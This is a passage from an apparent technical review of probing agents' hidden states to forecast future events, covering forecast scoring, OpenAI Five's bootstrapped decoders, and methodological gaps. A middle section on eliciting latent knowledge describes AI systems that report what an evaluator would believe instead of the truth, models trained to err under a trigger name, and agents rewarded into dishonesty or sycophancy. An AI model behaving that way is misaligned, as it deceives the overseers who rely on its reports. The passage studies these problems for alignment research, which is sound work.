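A probe for a present fact can in principle be right every time, but this may be impossible for a future event. If a capture has a 60 per cent chance of happening, the best yes-or-no answer is "yes", and it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. In general, when the chance at a given moment is p, the best possible accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p.

Even a perfect forecaster can therefore get a low score on the measure described earlier. Suppose the chance of a capture is 60 per cent at half of the moments and 20 per cent at the other half. A forecaster that knows these chances exactly answers "yes" in the first half and "no" in the second, and is right 70 per cent of the time. Captures follow 40 per cent of all moments, so always answering "no" would be right 60 per cent of the time. The perfect forecaster therefore achieves (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60),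 or 25 per cent of the gain between that baseline and 100 per cent accuracy. If the chance were 60 per cent at every moment, it would achieve none of the gain.

The ceiling also differs between agents. It may have been higher for the stronger football players, whose games were perhaps more predictable.

### Scoring probabilities

A yes-or-no answer discards most of the information in a good forecast. A decoder that outputs probabilities can instead be tested for calibration, meaning that when it gives an event a probability of 60 per cent, the event follows about 60 per cent of the time. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) applies a similar test to a language model, comparing the rate of correct answers that its probe predicts with the actual rate, and finds the probe reasonably calibrated.

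Calibration alone isn't enough. In the example with chances of 60 and 20 per cent, a decoder that always says 40 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell the two kinds of moment apart. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises this failure as well. It is the average of

(q − y)²

where q is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

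p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can reduce the second term to zero by giving the true chance, but no forecast can change the first. For an event with a 60 per cent chance, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, and a forecast of 1 has 0.40. In the example with two kinds of moment, the perfect forecaster scores 0.20 and the decoder that always gives 40 per cent scores 0.24. This difference of 0.04 is small, but it is the largest improvement any decoder could make over the constant forecast.

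### Replaying one moment many times

Replaying a game from the same moment can show how likely an event was, not just whether it happened. The researcher saves the complete state at that moment, including the hidden states of all the agents, and plays on from there 100 times with different random numbers. If 60 of the replays lead to a capture, she estimates the chance at 60 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points. She can then compare the decoder's probability with this estimate instead of a single 0 or 1, which removes most of the noise that chance adds to the score.

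The replays must vary whatever the agent can't observe. Suppose an opponent is waiting behind a wall, out of the agent's sight. If every replay starts with the opponent there, perhaps only 10 per cent lead to a capture, even though the best estimate from what the agent has seen might be 60 per cent. A decoder of the agent's hidden state that outputs 60 per cent would then look badly wrong. To get the right estimate for comparison, the researcher would have to replay many different situations that fit everything the agent had observed, in proportion to how likely each one is. This is rarely practical in a large game.

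When a researcher can't restart the real environment, she can run the agent in a learned model of it. Chung and colleagues did this for DRC and IMPALA, and gave the next five simulated steps to the decoder. With an accurate model, this method predicted actions and events better than reading the plans of agents that search explicitly. When they made the model less accurate, its predictions of actions generally worsened more than predictions based on explicit plans.

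Simulation also cannot show whether an agent looks ahead, because running the agent would predict its behavior just as well if the agent never did. Replays can give a decoder better labels, but the researcher still has to find out how much of the future the decoder can predict from the hidden state.

### The agent's own forecast of reward

Many agents already produce one forecast of the future. In a common family of training methods called actor-critic methods, one part of the network, the critic, learns to estimate the total reward to come:

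V(h_t) ≈ E[r_{t+1} + γ · r_{t+2} + γ² · r_{t+3} + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, E means the expected value, and γ is the discount factor, a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This estimate is the agent's value function. If the only reward is 1 for winning and γ is 1, it is an estimate of the probability of winning.

When an agent can receive several kinds of reward, the value estimate combines them into one number. Ignoring discounting, a value of 0.6 could mean a 60 per cent chance of a capture worth 1 point, or a certain reward of 0.6 for picking up the flag. An event that brings no reward affects the value only through its effect on later rewards, so we can't read directly from the value function whether the agent will take the left-hand corridor.

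A general value function extends the idea by replacing the reward with 1 whenever a chosen event occurs. Chung and colleagues point out that the result can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. With γ = 0.9, an agent certain to stand on the blue square for five steps in a row would have a value of about 4.1 at the first of those steps.

The critic can also be a poor forecaster. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues trained agents to play Pong and found that the critic mostly rated the two sides as even until the ball had already passed the agent. They also used the critic's outputs as labels for probes of the rest of the agent. Probes trained this way learn to predict the critic's estimates. When the critic is wrong, those estimates differ from what tends to happen, which probes can instead learn from the rewards that actually followed.

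The agent that Dumas and colleagues studied most had separate networks for the critic and the policy, so the critic's forecast was not an input to the policy. They used labelled probes and report finding the value in the policy network, but did not measure how accurate the probes were.

### Facts that nobody can label

Waiting and replaying don't help if the evaluator can't recognise the correct answer even afterwards. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. A trained predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses the series whose forecast looks best to people. The forecast might look perfect for a series that lets a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense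 have taken the tampering into account to forecast the false picture. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such facts honestly.

The natural approach, which resembles probing, is to train a decoder called a reporter to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions. Researchers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it will also be right in harder cases. But two very different reporters fit the easy cases equally well. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents, and the human simulator computes what a person would believe after seeing the picture.

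| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: theft in plain view | No | No | No |
| Later: theft hidden by a false picture | No | No | Yes |

The honest reporter and the human simulator have the same training loss, so the labels give no reason to prefer the honest one. If people make mistakes in the labels, the human simulator fits better because it copies those mistakes.

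The Alignment Research Center, which published this work, later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which is to reward a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state even when the picture stays the same. The human simulator would seem to fail this test, but a dishonest reporter could pass it by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. The organisation wanted methods that work even in the worst case, so such a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

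### The impossibility argument

Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about this ambiguity. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. An agent is robustly capable under a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them, and it is an evaluation simulator if it answers as the evaluator would. They assume that feedback can depend only on what the developers observe.

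The first result concerns evaluators whose mistakes the agent can predict. Suppose an engineer labels computer programs as correct or faulty and always overlooks one type of bug. An agent gets more reward by saying that programs with only that type of bug are correct, so every robustly capable agent will be dishonest about them. If she instead mislabels 5 per cent of programs at random, the true answer is still the best guess at her label, so honesty still gets the most reward.

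The main result covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. The argument has five steps:

1. One possible goal is to give the true answer, and another is to give the answer that the evaluator would believe.
2. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers achieve both goals.
3. Under some conditions outside training, such as programs with very subtle bugs, the evaluator is wrong and the two goals require different answers.
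4. An agent that always pursues the second goal is therefore perfect in training and dishonest later.
5. A training method that is indifferent between agents that are perfect in training may produce this agent.

No such method can therefore be certain to produce an honest agent. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on the word "indifferent", which means that, for all the developers know, the method might produce either agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest one is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, often simpler ones, and might favour honest agents. The first four steps show only that correct behaviour in training can't rule out the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for goals in general, so the difficulty isn't specific to honesty.

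The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each answer is a single best guess. Asking for probabilities and scoring them with the Brier score would not avoid the problem, because computing the score requires knowing what actually happened. If the evaluator supplies that information, the forecast that scores best is the probability that she will say "yes". The first result also requires that the agent's answers not affect the world except through its reward. An agent's moves in a game seldom meet this condition, but the main result doesn't need it.

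### Ways around the theorem

There seems to be no direct published reply to Friedl and colleagues, but several studies bear on their assumptions. The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, whereas probes read the inside of a network. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For instance, with Bob in the prompt, a model checking addition accepted a sum whose first digit was one too high. They then fitted linear probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob.

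The training labels fit both the correct answer and the answer that the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned to find either. On average, the best kind of probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap in AUC between following Bob's errors (0.53) and following the truth (0.87). So probes can often find the truth even when the labels are ambiguous in this way. But the same networks had just learned to give correct answers for Alice, which may have made those answers unusually easy to find. Methods that did not use the labels to find a direction did worse, and one version recovered only 15 per cent.

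Another approach is to choose training cases where the simulator would fail. *Split Personality Training* (2026) aims to train a language model to report honestly on its own answers. The system that writes the training examples knows which hidden instructions produced each answer, so the model can't match those examples just by simulating a reviewer who sees only the answer. However, it could still learn to simulate the better-informed system.

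In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell a model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then describe a better evaluator when they use the model. In one experiment, the reward encouraged a model to agree with users' wrong answers to one-digit additions. With these descriptions, the model accepted 22 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 48 per cent under ordinary training. But the method worked in only six of nine repeats, and the researchers knew exactly how unreliable each simulated evaluator was, which developers usually won't know when they can't check the facts.

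*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing what the labels mean. Ward co-wrote both this paper and the impossibility paper. The proposed predictor would treat "someone said that the diamond is there" as an observation, and "the diamond is there" as a separate unknown fact that might explain it. Matching people's statements would then be a different task from stating the truth. But the predictor would still have to learn what the second sentence means from cases with direct measurements or other evidence, and it could learn the wrong meaning for cases without them. The paper specifies what the system for separating claims from facts must do, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

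In most games, researchers can use the engine to check facts about hidden objects, so an ELK problem is more likely to arise with the agent's intentions. Suppose a researcher uses hindsight labels to train a decoder to show which tower an agent intends to attack. If nobody interferes, the agent's intention and the outcome give the same label, but when a defender predictably stops the attack, the label records the outcome. The decoder that fits the labels best is therefore one that forecasts outcomes. In a match described by Raiman and colleagues, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower and stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend. OpenAI Five may have changed its plan, or the prediction may have changed because the attack was now likely to fail. Labels based on events can't show which explanation is right.

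## How was OpenAI Five's hidden state used to predict future events?

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Towers guard the routes to each base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI (2019) described this as the first time an AI system had beaten the world champions in an esports game.

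Many decisions in Dota 2 bring a benefit only minutes later. Yet the agents chose one action at a time, such as moving or attacking, and had no component designed to store a plan like "destroy the middle tower, then enter the base". Raiman and colleagues suspected that the hidden state contained such plans, because it was one of the few places where an agent could keep the information needed to coordinate a long series of actions. They tested this by training decoders to predict future events from the hidden state.

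### A game much longer than its training slices

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the agents. Each agent acted on every fourth frame of the game, about 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times per game. At every step it received some 16,000 values describing what its team could see, including the positions and health of heroes and buildings. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, combined these values with information from earlier steps. All five heroes ran on copies of one network, with the same weights and nearly the same observations, but each had its own hidden state.

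The agents learned mostly by playing against themselves, using PPO, the stronger of the two training algorithms in the hidden-automaton study. The machines that ran the games sent their data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. Early in the project, the machines had sent data only after each game ended. By the time that data reached the training algorithm, it could be several hours old and the agent had changed thousands of times. Berner and colleagues found that updates based on such old data were often useless or harmful.

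The researchers trained the decoders on the same 34-second slices while the agent was still training. The decoders were multi-layer perceptrons, small nonlinear networks that took the LSTM's state as input. The researchers blocked the training signal of every decoder but one from reaching the agent, as Das and colleagues did with their question-answering decoder. The exception was the decoder for the probability of winning, whose signal entered the LSTM with a very small weight. Predicting that probability was therefore partly an auxiliary task for the agent, and may have made it slightly easier to decode from the LSTM's state.

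Besides their doubts about saved games, Raiman and colleagues rejected hindsight labels because collecting complete games didn't fit this training system. That reason is more about convenience than principle. Old data harm an agent that is still learning from them, but a decoder can learn well from old games if the researcher also keeps the version of the agent that played them. The researchers later used 5,000 self-play games to choose thresholds and test the decoders. At 40 minutes each, these games would contain about 90 million steps per hero, compared with the 4.5 million situations in the Capture the Flag study. Training decoders on some of these games with hindsight labels would have shown whether the online method lost any accuracy.

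### Two rules for writing labels

The researchers wrote the labels backwards, starting from the end of each slice. For a milestone, such as a hero helping to destroy a particular tower, let x_t be 1 if the milestone occurs on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t)

The label is 1 on the frame just before the tower falls and γ^T on the frame T frames earlier. If the same milestone occurs twice in a slice, taking the maximum keeps only the nearer one, because γ^T is larger when T is smaller.

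Rewards add up, so they need a sum instead of a maximum:

y_t = γ · y_{t+1} + x_t

Here x_t is the size of the reward, for example for a kill. Two kills in quick succession give a larger label than one.

Both rules use the decoder's current prediction at the end of the slice as their starting value. A label computed partly from the decoder's prediction at a later moment is called bootstrapped.

Suppose a slice has only four frames, γ is 0.9, and the decoder predicts 0.5 at the boundary just after the fourth frame. The table shows the labels if no event occurs in the slice and if one occurs right after frame 2. In the last column, that event counts as a reward of 1.

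| Frame | Milestone rule, no event | Milestone rule, event after frame 2 | Reward rule, event after frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.900 | 1.228 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 1.000 | 1.365 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Boundary prediction | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If no event occurs, all four labels are the decoder's prediction, shrunk by 10 per cent for each frame. If an event occurs, the milestone labels for frames 1 and 2 no longer depend on the prediction, but the reward labels still do because more rewards may follow the first. At frame 2, for example, the observed reward contributes 1 point to the reward label and the prediction contributes 0.365.

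### Why guesses can be good labels

It may seem odd that a decoder can learn from its own guesses. To see why it can, first imagine that every game is complete and every label is exactly γ^T, or 0 if the event never happens. Two moments with the same hidden state may have different labels, because the game can continue in different ways. The decoder trains on the penalty

−y · log q − (1 − y) · log(1 − q)

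where q is its output. Averaged over all moments with the same hidden state, this penalty is lowest when q equals the average label. The best possible output is therefore

q(h_t) = E[γ^T | h_t]

Now cut the game into slices, and take a frame from which k steps remain before the boundary. If the event doesn't happen in those k steps, then T = k + T_b, where T_b is the delay counted from the boundary, and

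γ^T = γ^k · γ^(T_b)

The bootstrapped label replaces the unknown γ^(T_b) with the decoder's prediction at the boundary. If that prediction equals the average of γ^(T_b), the labels further back will usually be wrong for any single game but right on average, which is enough because the decoder learns only the average.

They become correct because some slices contain the event. The decoder first learns from these slices what the last half-minute before a tower falls looks like. It can then recognise such a situation at the end of the preceding slice, which gives that slice useful labels too. Repeating this carries information about real events back one slice at a time.

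The argument holds only if the hidden state at the boundary still contains everything relevant that the earlier one did. Suppose an agent registers that an enemy has gone to defend a tower, but has lost that information by the boundary, 20 seconds later. The boundary prediction can't reflect the defender's presence, so the label for the earlier frame won't either, even though the earlier hidden state contained that information. A decoder trained on complete games wouldn't have this problem.

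For the probability of winning, the researchers set γ to 1, so the label doesn't shrink with distance. Only the last slice of a game shows who won, so in every other slice the label for all 256 steps is the win probability predicted at the end of that slice. A 40-minute game has about 70 slices, so the result affects the labels in the opening minutes only through a chain of dozens of predictions. Berner and colleagues write that this method produced a degree of calibration and accuracy, but they give no measurements of either.

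### Predictions as value functions

The rule for rewards is a version of the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman introduced in his work on dynamic programming in the 1950s. In terms of expected values, it is

V(h_t) = E[x_t + γ · V(h_{t+1})]

A critic uses the same relation to learn to predict total reward. For example, in the UNREAL agent, Jaderberg and colleagues added up the rewards from a limited number of steps and used the network's own estimate for the rest. They computed that estimate with an earlier copy of the weights, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. Raiman and colleagues instead describe using the current decoder's predictions.

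The milestone rule fits a more general scheme from *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), which trained many small predictors at once on a mobile robot. Each predictor estimated a general value function, which predicts something about the future and is defined by four choices: which policy to assume, which signal to add up at each step, how likely the process is to stop on reaching each state, and what final value to add when it stops. None of these has to match the rewards or episodes of the task. For example, a prediction of how many more moves a game will last adds 1 per move and nothing at the end.

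In a milestone prediction for OpenAI Five, the policy is the one the agents already follow, and there is no reward until the process ends. The process ends with a reward of 1 when the milestone occurs. At every other step, it ends with probability 1 − γ and gives no reward. If the milestone is T steps away, the process reaches it with probability γ^T, so the expected reward is E[γ^T], which the decoder estimates.

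The output can therefore be read as the probability that the event happens before a clock with a random stopping time runs out. Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900, so the clock runs for 900 steps on average, or about two minutes. Berner and colleagues correctly warn that the outputs aren't calibrated probabilities of the event itself, but one could still test their calibration against the random clock. Using complete games, a researcher would average γ^T over all the moments when the decoder outputs 0.4 and check whether the result is near 0.4.

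For Sutton and colleagues, a value function is a form of knowledge because it can be checked in this way. It is accurate to the extent that its values match the returns that follow. In *Horde*, however, the knowledge is in each predictor itself. OpenAI Five's predictions come from the agent's hidden state and the decoder together, so their accuracy doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Likelihood and delay in one number

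The two-minute average confirms that each frame in the label rules is one step of the agent, which makes it easy to work out what the decoder should output for an event that is certain to happen.

| Delay | Steps | Ideal output for a certain event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |

(Raiman and colleagues round γ to 0.998. Taken literally, that figure would give 0.26 at 90 seconds, so the rounding matters.)

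"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes the output as a value that indicates how far in the future an event will occur. This is true only for events that are certain, because the output also depends on how likely the event is. An event that is certain to happen in 90 seconds gives about 0.47. An event with a 61 per cent chance of happening in 30 seconds, and no chance of happening at any other time, gives 0.61 × 0.78, which is also about 0.47, so a reader can't distinguish the two from the output alone.

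This affects how to read any result that depends on a threshold. Suppose the researchers count an output above 0.6 as "yes". An event that is sure to happen then gets a "yes" from about a minute before it happens, but an event with a 55 per cent chance never does, even one second before. If the output crosses the threshold earlier for a later version of the agent, that version may predict events further ahead, or it may just have become more likely to finish the attacks it starts.

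A second decoder with a shorter horizon would distinguish the two cases. With γ = 1 − 1/225, its average horizon would be 30 seconds. It would output 0.05 for the certain event at 90 seconds and 0.22 for the event with a 61 per cent chance of happening at 30 seconds. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), which builds on *Horde*, gives each predictive question its own time scale. Raiman and colleagues report only one discount factor for their milestones and rewards.

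### How the predictions changed during training

The decoders predicted future gold and kills, which places on the map a hero would reach, the hero's wealth rank within its team, and the destruction of buildings by either side. The main scores are for the building predictions. A "team objective" is an enemy building that the hero will help to destroy, and an "enemy objective" is an allied building that the other team will destroy. Raiman and colleagues chose thresholds on 4,000 games and then measured F1 and recall on 1,000 self-play games.

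Scores for team objectives peaked at about version 10,000 of the agent, while scores for enemy objectives kept rising until training ended at version 56,000. These versions probably come from Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the match against OG, because Berner and colleagues used the same range of versions in their own analysis and say they came from Rerun. Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

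The agent was still improving after the early peak. Rerun's skill rating rose from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000, on a scale where a lead of about 8 points means winning 80 per cent of games. Yet its own attacks did not become more predictable from its hidden state, at least by this measure. Predicting an enemy's attack may take longer to learn, because the agent has to make inferences about opponents it often can't see.

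Changes in the games or in the decoders' training could also explain the rise. F1 depends on how common the target is, and towers may fall more or less often as play improves. It isn't clear whether Raiman and colleagues tested every version on the same games. The decoders also trained alongside the agent, so those for later versions had probably had more training. A researcher could control for this by freezing each version of the agent and training a new decoder on the same amount of data from each.

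Raiman and colleagues also recorded the earliest moment at which a decoder correctly predicted each objective. Later versions produced earlier predictions, and they conclude that the agents plan objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. (They write "minutes" in the abstract, which the reported range doesn't support.) This is much longer than the 1.3 seconds of the Capture the Flag probes, but taking the earliest correct prediction favours long ranges. For example, a decoder that output "yes" at random 5 per cent of the time, with one independent answer every five seconds, would give 18 answers in the 90 seconds before a tower falls. The chance of at least one "yes" would be 60 per cent, so the decoder would appear to predict most of the towers.

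The real decoders surely did better than that, and their outputs change more smoothly. But the distribution of earliest correct predictions leaves out false alarms, and F1 penalises them only across all the predictions together. Supporting the claim about 90 seconds would require precision and recall for predictions made 90 seconds ahead, compared with how often a tower falls in any 90-second period.

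### Watching the chance of winning

The first of these predictions was the probability of winning, which OpenAI (2018) added in late June 2018 to see what outcome the network was predicting. OpenAI soon also used it to choose heroes, which the teams pick in turns before a game. The prediction on the first frame shows how good a line-up is, so OpenAI computed it for all 11 million possible match-ups and used a search to make the picks. At a public event that August, the predicted chance of winning was 95 per cent before the first game and 76 per cent before the second, and OpenAI Five won both. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose it a poor line-up. The predicted chance was only 2.9 per cent, and it lost. Each forecast favoured the side that won, but three games are too few to show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

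The researchers fed a recording of the first game against OG through successive versions of the Rerun agent and plotted each version's predicted chance of winning. Because every version processed the same game, differences in play can't explain the differences between the curves. Early versions were less confident. Later versions' predictions moved towards those of the original agent that had played the match, although the two agents had trained separately. The original agent's estimate fell about five minutes into the game, when the human team killed three of its heroes in quick succession. Its estimate reached 95 per cent after about 18 minutes, when OpenAI Five had killed three opponents in a row.

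The agreement between separately trained agents suggests that their predictions reflect something systematic about the game. It doesn't establish that the predictions are accurate, because agents that learned from similar self-play could share the same mistakes, and the result of a single game can't show whether a predicted chance of winning was right. It is unsurprising that a decoder can find the chance of winning, because the network's own critic learned to forecast rewards that included winning, and the network also received a small training signal from the win decoder.

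### Attacks in the matches against OG

Most of the other evidence from the matches consists of examples. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. By then, the decoders were also predicting attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which came 29 seconds later. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map 27 seconds before the team approached it. In the same game, a defender's arrival 36 seconds later ended the prediction of a further attack.

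Berner and colleagues describe a more informative case from the first game. Two heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, began attacking a tower, and the prediction that they would help destroy it rose. Human players then chased them away, and the prediction fell to almost zero. Half a minute later, creeps (the small computer-controlled soldiers that fight for each side) destroyed the tower. The decoder distinguished between the tower falling and these heroes bringing it down, since a decoder that only registered the tower's poor condition should have kept predicting its fall. In other cases, the decoders for four heroes predicted an attack while the fifth hero's did not, and that hero was busy elsewhere in the replay.

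A wrong prediction of death can still be useful. As enemies closed in on one hero, the decoder predicted that the hero would die soon, but it narrowly escaped. Raiman and colleagues suggest that such predictions can help people interpret what an agent is doing. If the predicted chance of death falls during a retreat, the retreat looks like an evasive manoeuvre, and a rising chance of a kill as two heroes approach an opponent suggests an attack. But the decoder would make the same predictions if it only estimated danger from the heroes' positions, so they don't show why the agent moved.

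These are all selected moments. The paper doesn't report how many others the researchers looked at, or how often the decoders predicted attacks that didn't happen.

### Comparisons the study lacks

Raiman and colleagues report no baseline that predicts from observations alone. Such a baseline is especially important for their agent because its observations include the position and recent health of each visible building, where every visible hero is, and who is attacking. If four heroes stand beside a damaged tower, a single observation is enough to predict that it will soon fall. It is less obvious that an observation could predict events 60 or 90 seconds ahead, but heroes take time to cross the map, and a group walking towards a tower already shows where it may attack.

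Berner and colleagues also don't report fitting a decoder to an untrained network. Version 0 appears in their plot of win predictions, but if its decoder was as untrained as the agent, it can't serve as a control. A fair control would need a fully trained decoder, because even a random LSTM carries some information from one step to the next. With tens of millions of examples, a nonlinear decoder could itself have learned that three heroes near a weak tower usually destroy it, even if the hidden state only contained their positions.

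The third gap is that nobody changed the hidden state to see what the agents would do. One decoder did influence the game, because the researchers' scripted rules used its predictions of wealth rank to decide which heroes would buy items that the whole team needed. But this doesn't show that the agent's network used the same information to choose actions.

Without these comparisons, the study still shows that a small nonlinear network can predict some objectives from OpenAI Five's hidden states well before they happen, and that the predictions for enemy objectives improved throughout training. The results don't show that the hidden state was a better source than the observations, or that the agents acted on what the decoders found. They also don't confirm that memory kept the agents on course. A hero that walked towards a tower a moment ago is now closer to it, so an agent that decided afresh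 at every step might well keep going. Whether the predictions are evidence of planning is a separate question.

### How errors pass through the labels

Bootstrapped labels add a source of error that a probe of the present doesn't have. When a decoder's prediction at a slice boundary is wrong, the error carries into the labels for the preceding slice. Discounting reduces it. Over a full slice, γ^256 is about 0.75, so an error of 0.10 at the boundary shrinks to 0.075 at the start. If an event occurs inside the slice, the milestone labels before it don't contain the error.

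Repeated errors can still build up. Suppose that in every slice the decoder adds 0.02 to what its labels imply, and no milestone occurs to correct it. The error at the start of a slice is then 0.02 plus three quarters of the error at the start of the next one. This error settles at about 0.08, four times the amount added in each slice. The chance of winning is not discounted, so its error would grow by 0.02 with every slice, reaching 0.20 after ten.

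Such errors probably don't inflate the published scores, though. Raiman and colleagues describe the test as predicting objectives in 1,000 games, which suggests that they compared the predictions with actual events. A decoder trained on bad labels would then tend to score lower. So the bootstrapping may have led them to underestimate what the hidden state contains, whereas the missing baselines could have led them to credit the agent with too much. These problems concern different claims, so they don't cancel out.

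### Bootstrapped predictions in later work

Researchers have since applied the same method to language models, usually to predict whether an answer will be correct. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained a two-layer network on a model's last-layer hidden states. At each token (a word or part of a word), the label was the network's own discounted prediction at the next token. At the end of the answer, the label came from the answer's quality. After training, the network's prediction from the question alone, before the model began its answer, served as an estimate of the question's difficulty.

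They called a question easy if the model got it right in all three attempts. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, their method separated easy from hard questions with an AUC of 94 per cent on MMBench, a general question set, and 86 per cent on MathVista, a mathematical one. A method based on the consistency of the model's answers scored 81 and 79 per cent. None of the five methods compared was a small classifier trained on the question's text, which would be the equivalent of an observation baseline. Long or technical questions may be harder for almost any model, and a classifier could learn that without access to the hidden states.

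OpenAI Five's researchers needed bootstrapping because their slices ended before the events did. Language models finish their answers quickly, so hindsight labels are available for every token. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) still argue for bootstrapping in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They say that a probe fitted directly to the final result can rely on fixed features of the question, whereas bootstrapped labels force its predictions to be consistent from step to step. But bootstrapping alone doesn't prevent this shortcut, because a probe that gives each question one score and repeats it throughout the answer is perfectly consistent if there is no discounting.

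For a second probe, Xu and colleagues made a different kind of label. They stopped the model at the end of each paragraph, had it complete the answer many times, and took the share of correct completions as its chance of success. The probe learned to predict how much each paragraph had raised or lowered that chance. These labels take more computation, but they don't contain the probe's own mistakes. A language model is easy to restart from a saved point because the researcher only has to restore the text so far.

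Their main advance over the OpenAI Five study was to intervene on the hidden state. They used the weights of their bootstrapped probe to find the 1 per cent of numbers in a layer's hidden state that mattered most to the probe's predictions, and called these value neurons. They then set them to zero while the model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to reason, worked on the MATH500 set of mathematical problems. They did this separately in each of four early layers.

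| Numbers set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Chosen by weight size | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important parts of a network | 65.8% |

The random control shows that deleting an arbitrary 1 per cent doesn't cause the same damage. Removing the value neurons from one layer also reduced accuracy on two more sets of reasoning problems by 40 and 16 points, while accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed by less than 4 points.

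This is good evidence that the model needs these numbers for reasoning, but weaker evidence that it uses them as an estimate of success. Xu and colleagues call their findings preliminary and mention that the value neurons may overlap with numbers that are unusually large for other reasons. In one layer, even removing the numbers chosen by Wanda, a method that doesn't take success into account, reduced accuracy from 75 to 48 per cent. Reasoning also requires much longer answers than factual recall, so small disturbances have more opportunity to accumulate. A more specific test would raise or lower the predicted chance of success without deleting anything, then check whether the model responds as expected, for example by abandoning a line of argument when the estimate falls.

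## Does predicting an agent's future show that it plans?

### Three explanations of a correct forecast

Suppose a decoder reads an agent's hidden state and correctly forecasts that a tower will fall within a minute. The situation may make this likely whatever the agent intends. If the tower has little health left and computer-controlled soldiers are already attacking it, it will fall under almost any policy, and the decoder only needs information about the tower's current condition.

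The agent may also have regular habits that the decoder has learned. For example, it might always attack the nearest tower after winning a fight. A decoder that detects the win can then forecast the attack, even if nothing in the hidden state represents the attack before it begins.

The agent may instead represent a future course of action and act on it. Its hidden state then represents the attack, and that representation is part of what causes its moves. Even this is not enough for planning as Bush and colleagues use the term, because they also require the agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences.

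The three explanations imply different results when a researcher compares the decoder with an observation baseline, changes the forecast in the hidden state, or gives the agent extra time to compute before it acts.

| Explanation | Observation baseline | Intervention on the hidden state | Extra thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Does about as well as the hidden state | Behaviour does not follow the new forecast | No improvement |
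| Habit | Does about as well, given enough data | Behaviour does not follow, unless the change triggers the habit | No improvement |
| Represented course of action | Does worse, especially when several courses are open | The agent follows the new course over many steps | Forecasts and play may both improve |

Each of the three tests has exceptions. A hidden state can beat the baseline without containing a plan, because the network may just arrange facts about the present more conveniently, as the football agents' network did with which player was closest to the ball. An intervention that makes the agent register a won fight may send it to the nearest tower out of habit rather than because of a plan. Extra time helps only an agent that can keep computing without acting, and it wouldn't help one that had already settled on a plan. But these exceptions are largely unrelated, so situation and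 habit are poor explanations for an agent that passes all three tests.

### What the baseline has to see

The comparison with a baseline is fair only if the baseline has the same information as the agent. This is easy to arrange in Sokoban, where an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, and earlier moves affect what can happen next only through where they have left the boxes and the agent. The current board is therefore enough for the baseline. (A stricter version would include the last few boards, since a recurrent agent might have a habit of continuing in the direction it was going.)

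In a game with hidden information, a baseline should receive more than the current observation. Suppose that in half of the recorded moments, an enemy walked out of sight ten seconds ago, heading for the agent. The agent retreats in 90 per cent of those moments and 10 per cent of the others, and the current observation looks the same in both cases. A baseline that receives only this observation can predict whether the agent retreats with at most 50 per cent accuracy. A decoder given a hidden state that retains the sighting can reach 90 per cent. The 40-point gap comes entirely from memory, though it could be mistaken for foresight, and a baseline that received the last ten seconds of play would close it.

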